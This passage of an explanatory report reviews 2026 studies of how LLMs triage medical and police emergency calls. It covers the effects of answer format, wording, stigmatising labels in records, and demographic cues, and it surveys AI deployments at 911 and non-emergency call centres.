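Their first experiment gave 17 new scenarios to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% when the models answered patient-style messages freely. The researchers also ran versions of the asthma scenario that differed only in the form of the answer, 25 times each. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered in its own words. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25, while both Claude models recommended it in all 25 runs either way. An earlier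 version of the paper, by David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera, covered only this experiment, and its title attributed the failures to the format, "not model capability".

The second experiment undercut that conclusion. It tested six models on the plain versions of the original 60 cases, with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 replacing GPT-5.2. The researchers had an LLM rewrite each case as a patient might tell it, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites and found that 8 of the 60 had changed the urgency or content, so the researchers replaced those eight.

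| Wording and answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, exam-style answer | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style wording, letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, free answers did slightly worse overall and much worse on the emergencies. For these cases, the answer format mattered far more than the wording of the message. The last two rows use identical messages, so the difference between 50% and 21% comes from the answer format. Between the first and last rows, the wording changed and the models could no longer explain their answers, yet emergency under-triage changed by only four points.

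Much of the 50% depends on how the answers were scored. Every free answer that counted as under-triage advised the patient to be seen the same day. The scale has no level for that, since C means within 24 to 48 hours and D means now. Two LLM judges rated these answers C. About 60% of the free answers also made going to the emergency department depend on something the patient was to check or report. A physician reviewed 23 of the models' answers and considered 20 safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they collected new responses for each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

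On the same 60 plain cases, ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0%, close to the six models' 81.8%. It had under-triaged one of the four plain emergency cases, or 25%, compared with 17% for the models. The original 52% isn't comparable with that 17% because it includes all 16 versions of each case, which the second experiment didn't run.

### Clarifying questions and instructions

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found little sign that the ban on clarifying questions did harm by itself, though it is a plausible cause of errors. When they added it to an otherwise unchanged prompt for asthma and ketoacidosis, GPT-5.2 stayed at 5 correct out of 10, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 6 to 7, and the Claude models stayed at 10. However, lifting the ban can't help much in a test that sends only one message, because any question in the reply goes unanswered. About a third of the free answers in the second experiment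 included a question for the patient. The researchers propose conversations with scripted patient replies as the most important missing test.

The same instruction also improved one model's triage and worsened another's. The researchers told nine model configurations to act as an experienced clinician doing remote triage and to distinguish how serious a problem is from how urgent it is. On the patient-style messages, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% with this instruction and 74.2% when it answered freely without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 80.8% to 66.7% with the instruction. Each figure with the instruction comes from a single run per case, but an organisation could plausibly get worse advice by copying a prompt from one model to another.

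### Has anyone answered the framing result?

The second experiment can't show whether remarks from friends change the advice, because the plain versions contain no such remarks. In a smaller part of the first experiment, though, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 original versions of the two emergencies in their symptom-only form. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its advice a great deal when the prompt included a remark.

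| Emergency care recommended by Claude Opus 4.6 | Without a remark | With a remark |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The ketoacidosis gap is too large to be chance, and it is more dangerous than anything in the original framing result. ChatGPT Health's shifts were in borderline cases and nearly always stayed within the acceptable range, whereas the ketoacidosis patients needed emergency care and Claude Opus 4.6 stopped recommending it. The reply therefore weakens the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies, but strengthens the evidence that a bystander's opinion can sway a model. However, the model had to answer with a letter in this comparison, and nobody has repeated it with free answers.

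In the released answers for the symptom-only asthma case, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care for the plain version and under-triaged all 15 others. Either almost any added detail lowered the urgency, or the plain version got the one correct answer by chance. Repeating each prompt ten times would probably have shown which explanation was right.

*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used the same 960 prompts to test OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical sources before answering. A friend's remarks had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.88). OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of responses to emergency cases, all where the prompt gave no objective findings, and over-triaged 68% of responses to home-care cases. It declined to choose a level in 65 responses, all for less urgent cases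 described by symptoms alone. Products therefore differ in how easily a friend's opinion sways them, and a buyer would have to test each one. A developer can look for such remarks in the patient's own message, but a clinician's dismissive comment may be deep in the medical record.

### Other models and real users

Later tests of other models haven't reproduced the 52%, but they used different cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 invented psychiatric cases. The models under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, and 97% of all their errors were toward more urgent care. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, with 20% correct, whereas ChatGPT Health had done best in the middle of its scale, so not all chatbots tend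 toward the middle levels.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also compared answer formats. The models recognised 94.4% of emergencies when they answered with letters and 96.2% when they wrote one-sentence free recommendations. Changing the LLM that wrote the patients' messages changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. These messages were more than 500 words long and included every fact needed for the decision, so format and wording may have had little room to affect the results. On respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 8% of high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1, with 50 such responses per model.

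Researchers or LLMs wrote the messages in all of these tests. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a randomized study with members of the public. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite it as evidence that people leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice from the model. They infer that their own complete, well-organised cases were a lenient test, and that real users would do no better.

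Fraile Navarro and colleagues object that patients not only say too little but also describe sensations indirectly, confuse one complaint with another and dwell on details that don't matter. A chatbot can ask about any of these. A single prepared message can't test whether its questions recover what the patient left out, because that depends on what the chatbot asks and how the patient replies.

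## Do labels and remarks in the record change who is seen first?

*Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that clinicians' remarks and labels such as "frequent visitor" can spread through a patient's record because staff copy text from older notes into newer ones. Several tests from 2026 measured how such remarks and labels affect an LLM's response. In most, they lowered the patient's priority or led to less treatment, and they usually had a larger effect than the patient's race or gender.

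### Patients who looked equally sick

Philip Jarrett, Andrew Jamieson and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center tested such labels using the records of real patients whose later course they knew. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the emergency records came from two academic hospitals, Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess. The team paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and had three open-source LLMs choose which of the two should get priority. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models gave priority well over half the time to the patient who later deteriorated.

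The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the model switched to the other patient. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%.

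Both figures are maxima, so most combinations of model and hospital did better. The label also always went to the patient who would deteriorate, so a model that ranks frequent visitors lower could only do worse. In a real waiting room, the label would sometimes belong to the patient who turns out to be fine, and ranking that patient lower would be harmless or even helpful. Still, the result shows that one line of history can outweigh clinical signs that had been enough for the model to choose correctly.

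In every comparison, the models were less likely to put the patient first when the record used stigmatising phrases than when it used neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the published examples differ in facts as well as tone. One pair contrasts "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months". Another contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin that day has a risk of overdose and bloodstream infection that a patient stable on treatment mostly doesn't have. The extra facts are clinically relevant and give reason for more concern, yet the models became less likely to put the patient first. To isolate tone, a tester would have to keep the 17 visits in both versions and add "frequent flyer" to only one.

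### Why outcomes make a stronger reference

Most triage tests score a model against answers set by doctors or nurses, so a bias the model shares with them counts as correct. Human triage shows racial gaps. Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, describes research by Dana Sax and colleagues in which Black patients had an 18.5% greater relative risk of under-triage than white patients. A model that copied those nurses' decisions exactly would reproduce the gap and still get full marks.

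Whether a patient later deteriorated doesn't depend on how anyone reacted to the wording of the file. It also distinguishes between patients a nurse would have rated at the same level, which a comparison with nurses' ratings can't do.

Outcomes are also an imperfect standard for who should have been seen first, because care changes them. Staff may have prevented a patient from deteriorating by rushing them to a bed, and that patient would then look in the data like the one who could have waited. Another patient may have deteriorated because staff neglected them over a label. And severe pain can justify priority for someone who is in no danger. These problems affect which patient counts as the right choice, but they can't explain why a model changes its choice within the same pair after one added line.

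### What a referral note adds

Patients often reach a specialist with a note that gives another doctor's opinion. Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such notes in *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, using 30 cases written by physicians, each phrased in three ways. They made 57 controlled changes to the demographics, the clinical context and the way the case was communicated. Five LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered more than 200,000 queries, with five repeats of every combination. Before any changes, the models agreed well with the experts (composite score 0.869).

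When the text described the patient as anxious, the models attributed the symptoms to psychological causes in 13.1% of answers, compared with 4.5% at baseline. A clinic relying on these answers might mistake joint disease for a mental health problem in almost nine more patients per hundred. Anxiety is poor evidence against a physical illness, since people with painful, undiagnosed symptoms have good reason to be anxious.

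A dismissive remark from the referring clinician also made the models less accurate, mainly by lowering the urgency they assigned. Friends' remarks swayed ChatGPT Health too, but following a referring doctor's remark is harder to call an error in general, because the doctor has usually examined the patient and their opinion carries some information. In the experiment, the remark was uninformative because the researchers added it without changing anything about the illness. A live system would have to give a colleague's view some weight, and the experiment can't show how much. Omar and colleagues recommend separating objective evidence from interpretation before the model judges the case, which at least makes it possible to choose that weight deliberately.

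### One sentence of doubt

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, studied remarks about the patient's character and honesty. They tested nine models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.0. They wrote one neutral case each for sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then inserted up to 21 stigmatising phrases of three kinds.

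- Doubt questions the patient's account, as when "still has 10/10 pain" becomes "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"
- Blame turns a difficulty into a personal failing, for example by calling a patient who has trouble getting to the pharmacy "noncompliant".
- Maligning uses demeaning descriptions, such as "narcotic dependent".

The models chose among four treatments, scored 0 for the least intensive, 50 for the two intermediate options and 100 for the most intensive. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the note contained stigmatising language. One such sentence changed decisions, and scores fell further as the researchers added more. Expressions of doubt did the most harm to treatment choices. Decisions about fibromyalgia, which has no confirming laboratory test, were affected most, perhaps because there was little objective evidence to counter the doubt.

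These were treatment decisions, so the study doesn't show that the same sentences would move a patient down a queue. A lower score also doesn't always mean worse care. In the sickle cell case, a 4 mg intravenous dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid, scored 100 points, and the wording of the note could change from "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" to "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A doctor might reasonably choose a smaller dose after reading the second version. Changing "has" pain to "is insisting" on it gives a doctor no such reason. The evidence also comes from only four underlying cases, although each had 128 demographic variants.

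The researchers tested two remedies on the most affected model for each condition, and neither removed the effect. Raising the model's reasoning effort to its maximum reduced the effect, but much less when the note was full of stigmatising phrases. Having the same model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding worked less well than extra reasoning. The main results came from models with reasoning switched off or at its minimum, so they probably overstate the effect for a hospital that leaves reasoning on.

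### Swapping the patient's gender

Young and Matthews changed the patient's gender and first name, which shouldn't matter for most complaints, in 9,346 emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess. The triage level changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Most of these changes probably have nothing to do with gender, although the rates look much larger than the label effects above.

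The evidence comes from another part of the same experiment, where the researchers removed name, age and gender from every case. The two versions of a pair had differed only in name and gender, so removing those details should have made them identical. Any remaining flips are then repeat noise, though Young and Matthews present them as a result of the remedy. The last column of the table, calculated from their flip rates and ratios, gives the share of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level minus the share in which the man did.

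| Model | Flip rate, gender and name swapped | Flip rate, name, age and gender removed | Flips against women for each flip against men | Net shift against women, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | +4.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

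For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, the flip rate was as high or higher when the case gave no gender. The comparison isn't exact, because removing age may add noise by making some cases harder to classify. Still, Nemotron's 43.8% flip rate is better evidence of inconsistency than of gender bias. Gemini, by contrast, changed only two answers (0.4%) when the researchers ran 499 identical cases through it twice, so nearly all of its 11.7% flip rate came from the swap.

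Even in Gemini, the cause may be the name as much as the gender. Incidental name changes, such as replacing one Black woman's name with another (Keisha with Aaliyah), flipped 18.5% of Gemini's answers. Some of those flips may be due to hosting, because the name swaps ran on one service and the originals on another. DeepSeek ran on a single service, and same-gender name swaps flipped 9.9% of its answers, less than the share that appeared to change when the same prompt was repeated.

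The direction of the flips is stronger evidence of gender bias. When DeepSeek's answers differed, the woman got the less urgent level more than twice as often as the man. In chest pain cases the split was 91 to 10. The flip rate alone would not have revealed this serious bias, and neither would comparing outcomes by group. Among patients to whom DeepSeek gave the same level, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

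Instructions were an unreliable remedy. Telling the models to ignore demographics left DeepSeek's ratio at 2.12, while Gemini's fell from 1.34 to 1.10. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini put 93% of patients in level 1, the most urgent. Removing the demographic details guarantees equal treatment because it makes the two versions identical, but it reduced agreement with the nurses' levels in all five models. Removing age probably caused some of that drop.

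### Why studies disagree about race and gender

Omar and colleagues detected no effect of race, socioeconomic status or a language barrier, and Jarrett's team found no consistent harm from adding race, language or insurance status. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, did find an effect of race. They gave versions of Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama 120 real emergency cases, changing only the patient's stated race. Changing "White" to "Black" altered the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. Most of these changes were toward more urgent care (99 more urgent and 11 less urgent in Llama, 63 and 26 in Phi-4). The net shift toward more urgent care for Black patients was between 2.6 and 7 percentage points.

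Jarrett's and Wang's results can both be true. Jarrett's team looked for details that lowered a deteriorating patient's priority, whereas Wang and colleagues counted changes in both directions. If adding "Black" to a patient's summary makes a model rate the case as more urgent, an audit that counts only harm to the labelled patient will miss this favourable treatment, which could delay someone else in a real queue.

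Sample size also matters. Omar and colleagues' 200,000 queries came from 30 underlying cases, and repeating a case doesn't show how other patients would fare. At DeepSeek's flip rate of 12%, one pass through 30 cases would produce three or four flips, too few to reveal a two-to-one split. The ChatGPT Health test was also too small to rule out a sizeable racial gap, although UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* treats its results as free of the biases in other studies. The problem is milder for Wang and colleagues, whose 1,440 readings per model came from 120 cases.

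An average over all patients can hide a bias that appears only with certain complaints. DeepSeek's bias, for example, was strongest with chest pain. Young and Matthews interpret *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) similarly, saying that preferences about sex and race emerged only in specific clinical contexts. The choice of models and outcomes probably explains more of the disagreement than averaging does. Mahmud Omar led both the rheumatology study and the research behind UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, which found demographic effects in nine LLMs across 1,000 emergency cases.

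Huang and colleagues compared wording with demographics and found that wording had far larger effects. Their comparison favoured wording, though, because they set a word or two about race or gender against as many as 21 stigmatising phrases. Omar and colleagues made a more even comparison and also found larger effects from wording. For the models in these two studies, remarks in the record seem to be the larger problem. DeepSeek's treatment of women with chest pain is still a good reason to keep testing demographics.

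Tests that only swap a demographic label also miss indirect effects. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) added 32 kinds of background detail to 220 emergency visits and asked GPT-4o-mini for a triage level. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. In the hospital's data, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients of similar urgency, so the model could favour White patients without any mention of race.

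Some of Zhang's details shifted the urgency in the same direction whether they were worded favourably or unfavourably. Zhang concludes that the model was reacting to certain words without understanding them. But any extra sentence might have had this effect, and the study didn't include an irrelevant sentence as a control. Several details were also medically relevant, such as a hospital discharge within the past two weeks, so a change in urgency wasn't always a mistake.

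### When a psychiatric history is evidence

A psychiatric history is relevant when it changes what might be wrong or how quickly the patient could get worse, and it can then be a reason to act sooner. Current suicidal thoughts can justify level 2 on the Emergency Severity Index. A drowsy patient who has taken an overdose before may have taken another. Lithium, a common treatment for bipolar disorder, can build up to toxic levels in a dehydrated patient.

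A psychiatric history misleads when someone uses it to explain a physical symptom, mistaking chest pain for panic or breathlessness for anxiety. Clinicians call this diagnostic overshadowing. Jarrett's psychiatric result fits this pattern, because adding the history lowered the priority of people who were about to deteriorate. The result doesn't show why the model changed its choice, however.

To find out whether the lower priority is ever justified, a hospital would need to compare patients with and without a psychiatric history who have the same complaint and similar vital signs. If those with a history deteriorate just as often, there is no basis for giving them lower priority. Jarrett's experiment can't show this, because the researchers chose where to insert the history. A hospital can use its own past records, as long as it allows for the possibility that staff treated the two groups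 differently.

A quicker check is to add the same psychiatric history to a suspected overdose and to a case of crushing chest pain. It should raise the urgency of the overdose and barely change that of the chest pain. A model that lowers the urgency of both is using the history as a stereotype. Panic attacks cause some chest pain, so a history of them may slightly reduce the chance of a heart attack, but that is a weak reason to delay an electrocardiogram, which takes only minutes.

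## Would an emergency call get the same priority if the caller described it differently?

A triage nurse can look at the patient, but an emergency call-taker has only the caller's account. StatPearls, a medical reference work, notes that the category of an ambulance call therefore depends on how near the caller is to the patient, how well the caller and dispatcher understand each other, and what the dispatcher asks. Police call-takers have the same problem, and their callers are often describing a stranger.

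### How a call gets its priority

Many centres give call-takers a script. Clawson and Dernocoeur describe the medical version in *The Principles of Emergency Medical Dispatch*. The call-taker asks key questions, and the answers lead to one of six levels, named OMEGA, ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE, DELTA and ECHO in rising order of urgency. Each service decides what to send at each level. The Police Priority Dispatch System uses the same names for police calls.

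A script should make priority depend less on framing, because callers get the same questions whether they start by apologizing or screaming. The answers that affect priority are mostly facts. The City of Portland, for example, lists immediate danger, injuries, whether the incident is happening now and whether it could get worse as factors, along with how many officers are free.

But scripts are far from universal. Drawing on their experience as police dispatchers, Simpson and Orosco (2021) write in *Re-assessing measurement error in police calls for service* that they know of little standardization in how agencies classify calls. In Arlington, Texas, the call-taker enters a type of call, such as burglary or shooting, and software assigns a priority based largely on that type, according to the city's *What happens when you call 911?* The choice of type can then decide the response. Jessica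 Gillooly, a sociologist and former call-taker, says in an article by Andrea Grant that a call-taker may have seconds to code a mental health call as "suicidal subject", "welfare check" or "emotionally disturbed person", each with a different priority.

### Fifteen calls and eleven models

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the police system into a test for LLMs. They merged CHARLIE into BRAVO, because the two have the same published description, and scored the remaining five levels from 1 to 5.

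| Level | Score | Definition given to the models |
|---|---|---|
| OMEGA | 1 | No officer needed, a telephone report is enough |
| ALPHA | 2 | Not urgent, routine information or follow-up |
| BRAVO | 3 | More urgent, such as past crimes, minor hazards or possible dangers nobody witnessed |
| DELTA | 4 | Officers needed immediately for violence or for crimes in progress or just over |
| ECHO | 5 | Immediate danger that needs specialists who would not routinely attend |

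The researchers wrote 15 short calls in two versions each. In five, one version gave a person Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not. In another five, a caller, victim or suspect was a man in one version and a woman in the other. In the last five, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or didn't mention race. An interpreter prepared Mandarin versions with Chinese street names and institutions. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to judge only the incident and reply with one priority level.

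The researchers tested eleven models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Flash, MiMo V2 Pro, MiniMax M2.5, UI-TARS 1.5 7B, DeepSeek V3.2, ERNIE 4.5 and Mistral Large. They ran each model on every version 30 times at temperature zero, which produced 19,800 answers (15 calls × 2 versions × 11 models × 2 languages × 30 runs). For each combination of model, call and language, they subtracted one version's average score from the other's.

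Six of the calls describe violence in progress, such as a stabbing, a street fight or a hostage-taking. The average shift for these calls, ignoring direction, was 0.015 levels. For the other nine, which include loitering, an abandoned bag and a stolen bicycle, it was 0.207. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from these nine calls. The researchers seem to have divided the calls this way after seeing the results, which makes their significance tests look stronger than they should, but the division is a natural one.

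The effect on the caller depends on which priority levels the call moves between. A move from BRAVO to DELTA determines whether officers set off immediately, while a move from ALPHA to OMEGA can determine whether any officer deals with the case. IAED Journal's *Changing Times* says agencies can add a set of questions for callers who would rather report online.

Guey and colleagues describe the workplace hostage call, which has confirmed casualties, as an ECHO case, yet they report that every model rated the violent calls DELTA. The models were consistent, but by the paper's own label they all rated the hostage call one level too low. The audit measures only differences between versions of a call, so it doesn't count this as an error.

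The test may be harder than real use for the ambiguous calls, because the models read a finished transcript and could not ask questions. A call-taker who hears about an abandoned bag can ask what it looks like and whether its owner has come back. A simulation could include those questions. In *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one LLM agent plays a medical caller and another plays the dispatcher. Four physicians assessed 100 invented cases and found that the dispatcher contacted the right other services in 94% of them. The study didn't keep the patient fixed while changing the caller's manner, but its design would allow that.

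### One cue, opposite effects

The next table gives the average shift across all eleven models, this time with its direction. A positive number means the detail raised the priority.

| Call | Detail | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a bag in a subway station | Islamic dress or Muslim name | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| Man with a backpack stands near a monument | Islamic dress or Muslim name | −0.233 | −0.261 |
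| Stranger follows someone home | Victim is a woman, not a man | +0.267 | +0.368 |
| Screams next door, bruises the next day | Neighbour is a woman, not a man | +0.091 | +0.202 |
| Man follows the caller home | Suspect is Black | −0.220 | −0.110* |
| Drunk, aggressive man outside a bar | Suspect is Black | +0.116 | +0.062* |

\* Not statistically significant.

A Muslim name or Islamic dress raised the priority of the call about the bag and lowered the priority of the call about the man at the monument. Nine of the eleven models raised the bag call's priority in English, and eight did in Mandarin. The monument result comes from a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered that call's priority by 1.667 levels in English and by two levels in Mandarin, and DeepSeek V3.2 lowered it by 1.533 levels in Mandarin. Without those two models, the average Mandarin shift would be slightly positive, at about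 +0.07.

Guey and colleagues conclude that the models aren't simply amplifying a stereotype, which would push every call the same way. They suggest that safety training may have reduced reactions to race in particular, but their data can't confirm it. The models' ratings may also have depended on how credible the caller seemed. Someone who reports a man for standing near a monument and mentions his religious dress may suspect him because of the dress. If so, the detail helps indicate how far to trust the report, and a lower priority isn't clearly a mistake. That defence is weaker when the man is following someone home, because being followed is alarming whatever the follower looks like.

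The race results compare calls that say "Black man" with calls that don't mention race, so they can't separate the effect of race from the effect of adding a description. A version with "white man" would show whether any description has the same effect. Each result also comes from a single short story.

This also weakens the paper's ranking of models. DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest average shift (0.269), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.221), while Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest (0.033). More than half of Claude's figure comes from the monument call. A centre choosing between models would learn more from testing them on its own common calls, which it can do with the researchers' published code.

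### English and Mandarin

The overall average shift was similar in the two languages, at 0.133 in English and 0.128 in Mandarin, but the effects of individual characteristics differed. Gender had about twice as large an effect in Mandarin (0.154 against 0.079), while race had about twice as large an effect in English (0.109 against 0.055). Religious appearance had a somewhat larger effect in English (0.210 against 0.176). The average shift went the same way in both languages in nine of the 15 calls, went opposite ways in three, and was zero in three.

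An English-only audit would therefore have missed half of the gender effect in Mandarin. Language may not be the only cause, because the Mandarin calls were also set in China, where "a Black man" is a rarer description than in an American city. A tester could separate the effects of language and location by running Mandarin calls set in the United States. American centres would need that test anyway if they used one model for callers in several languages.

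### Greetings or randomness?

The researchers added an opening and a closing phrase to each transcript, such as "Hi, can you hear me?" and "Okay, that is all." They drew the phrases from ten pairs and gave both versions of a call the same pair in each run, so that any effect of the phrases would cancel out. Since running a model at temperature zero should remove randomness, they attribute all the variation among its 30 answers to these phrases.

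The paper's own numbers cast doubt on whether identical text always got an identical answer. According to the paper, each pair appeared three times in the 30 runs. If the answers had been the same each time, the average score would be the average of ten whole numbers, and every shift would be a multiple of 0.1. But the paper reports shifts of 0.967, −1.667 and −1.533, and eight of the eleven individual shifts it quotes are not multiples of 0.1.

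Either some models gave different answers to identical text, or the draw didn't use each pair exactly three times. An uneven draw is plausible because the paper also describes the choice of phrases as random. Varying answers are also plausible because the researchers sent their requests through OpenRouter, which can pass them to different hosts. The researchers have released the models' answers, which should show what happened if the files record the phrases.

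The answer affects how to interpret the 0.207. If a model chose at random between two neighbouring levels, picking each half the time, the averages for 30 runs of each version would differ by about 0.10 even if the cue had no effect. Ignoring the direction of shifts keeps these chance differences from cancelling out. Randomness could therefore account for part of the figure for ambiguous calls, where models are most likely to waver. It couldn't explain the bag result, because this kind of noise, averaged over eleven models, would rarely exceed 0.08, and the English shift was 0.385.

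If the phrases did cause the variation, that would arguably be worse, because a greeting could then change the priority of a police call. It would also be a direct test of incidental wording, which the demographic cues are not. Guey and colleagues don't report results for each phrase, and none of their versions changes how frightened, rambling or apologetic the caller sounds.

### How consistent are human call-takers?

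Simpson and Orosco studied 515,155 calls to police in Chandler, Arizona, from 2013 to 2019. Call-takers classified 93% of calls accurately when the event was in progress and 83% when it probably was not. Guey and colleagues see a parallel in this study, where clear calls also produced more agreement than ambiguous ones.

Simpson and Orosco sorted 109 types of call into 30 categories and counted a call as "accurate" if the officer closed it in the category the call-taker had assigned. They didn't examine priorities, however. Their in-progress group includes burglar alarms, which matched 99% of the time because a ringing alarm leaves little to interpret. Assault, where the LLMs were steadiest, matched only 51% of the time. An officer who changes an assault to a domestic disturbance may still think the call deserved an immediate response, so the two studies are compatible but provide little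 support for each other.

*Lights and Sirens* (Gillooly, 2022) helps to show that the officer's category depends partly on the call-taker's, so it is not an independent check. The study covers 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults at a centre in southeast Michigan. Calls reached call-takers almost at random, so differences in how often call-takers chose "high priority" reflect the call-takers more than the calls. Gillooly found significant differences and used them to study calls that became high priority because of who answered. Officers at the scene were about three times as likely to rate these calls high priority as they were on average. A summary by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024) gives the effect as 42 percentage points and the number of call-takers as 31.

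An unjustified priority can therefore affect what happens after the call. Officers who arrive expecting danger may interpret what they see accordingly. The Council on Criminal Justice says they may be more willing to use force, but that nobody has tested this.

Gillooly measured disagreement between people, which is closer to repeat noise than to framing sensitivity. Neither study gave call-takers the same event in different words, so there is no human figure to compare with the LLMs' shifts. The models gave lower priority to calls about a Black man, but Guey and colleagues cite research by Pandey on 911 calls in Columbus, Ohio, that found human bias in the opposite direction. Even if people and models were equally biased, a caller in Michigan might reach an alarmist call-taker or a relaxed one, while a centre that used a single model would apply the same bias to everybody.

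### What emergency centres use

In the most recent count, 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). That figure includes centres that are only considering a system. The 740 respondents wanted AI to start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. A 2025 survey of 1,379 staff counted each use separately. It was a joint project of NENA, the professional association for 911 staff, and Carbyne, which sells call-handling software (NENA, 2025, *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available*). In *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, Carbyne's chief executive, Elichai (2025), reports that among respondents who had adopted AI, a quarter used live transcription, 19% used translation and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

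Transcription and translation tools only assist staff, at least formally. The same is true of a system in Hamilton County, Tennessee. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, says it alerts supervisors when it detects certain keywords in a call, so that they can listen in. A caller who describes an emergency without the expected words won't trigger the alert. The Danish company Corti sells software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and alerts the call-taker, who still decides what to send.

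AI agents that answer the phone have spread quickly on non-emergency lines. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts said in August 2026 that it would introduce one gradually (Firehouse, *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). Police in Colorado Springs launched one in September (Smith, *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*, 2026), and Boulder's police followed in October with an agent called Ashley (*Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). The centre for Salt Lake County scheduled its launch for 4 December, with 911 calls still going to a person. It receives about 850,000 calls a year, of which 600,000 are non-emergency, and officials told KSL that about 70% of those are routine questions (*AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*).

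None of these agents is reported to rank emergencies, but they do make one triage decision: whether a caller on the non-emergency line needs a person immediately. Simpson and Orosco point out that people report emergencies on these lines too. The callers most likely to do so may be those who play their problem down, and wording matters when an apologetic caller has a real emergency. Salt Lake's director told KSL that the agent is "set very sensitive" and transfers any emergency straight away. Erring towards transferring calls is sensible, but it doesn't show how often the agent misses an emergency. A centre could measure that by having staff phone in with the same emergency, described calmly, fearfully and apologetically.

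Similarly, the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that the government doesn't currently support AI answering 999 calls, though it supports transcription and the triage of 101, the police's non-emergency number. In 2025, Thames Valley Police and their neighbours in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight launched a virtual assistant called Bobbi. City AM's *AI to answer your 101 calls, leaving 999 calls to humans* reports that Bobbi answers routine questions and passes on anything that may need a person.

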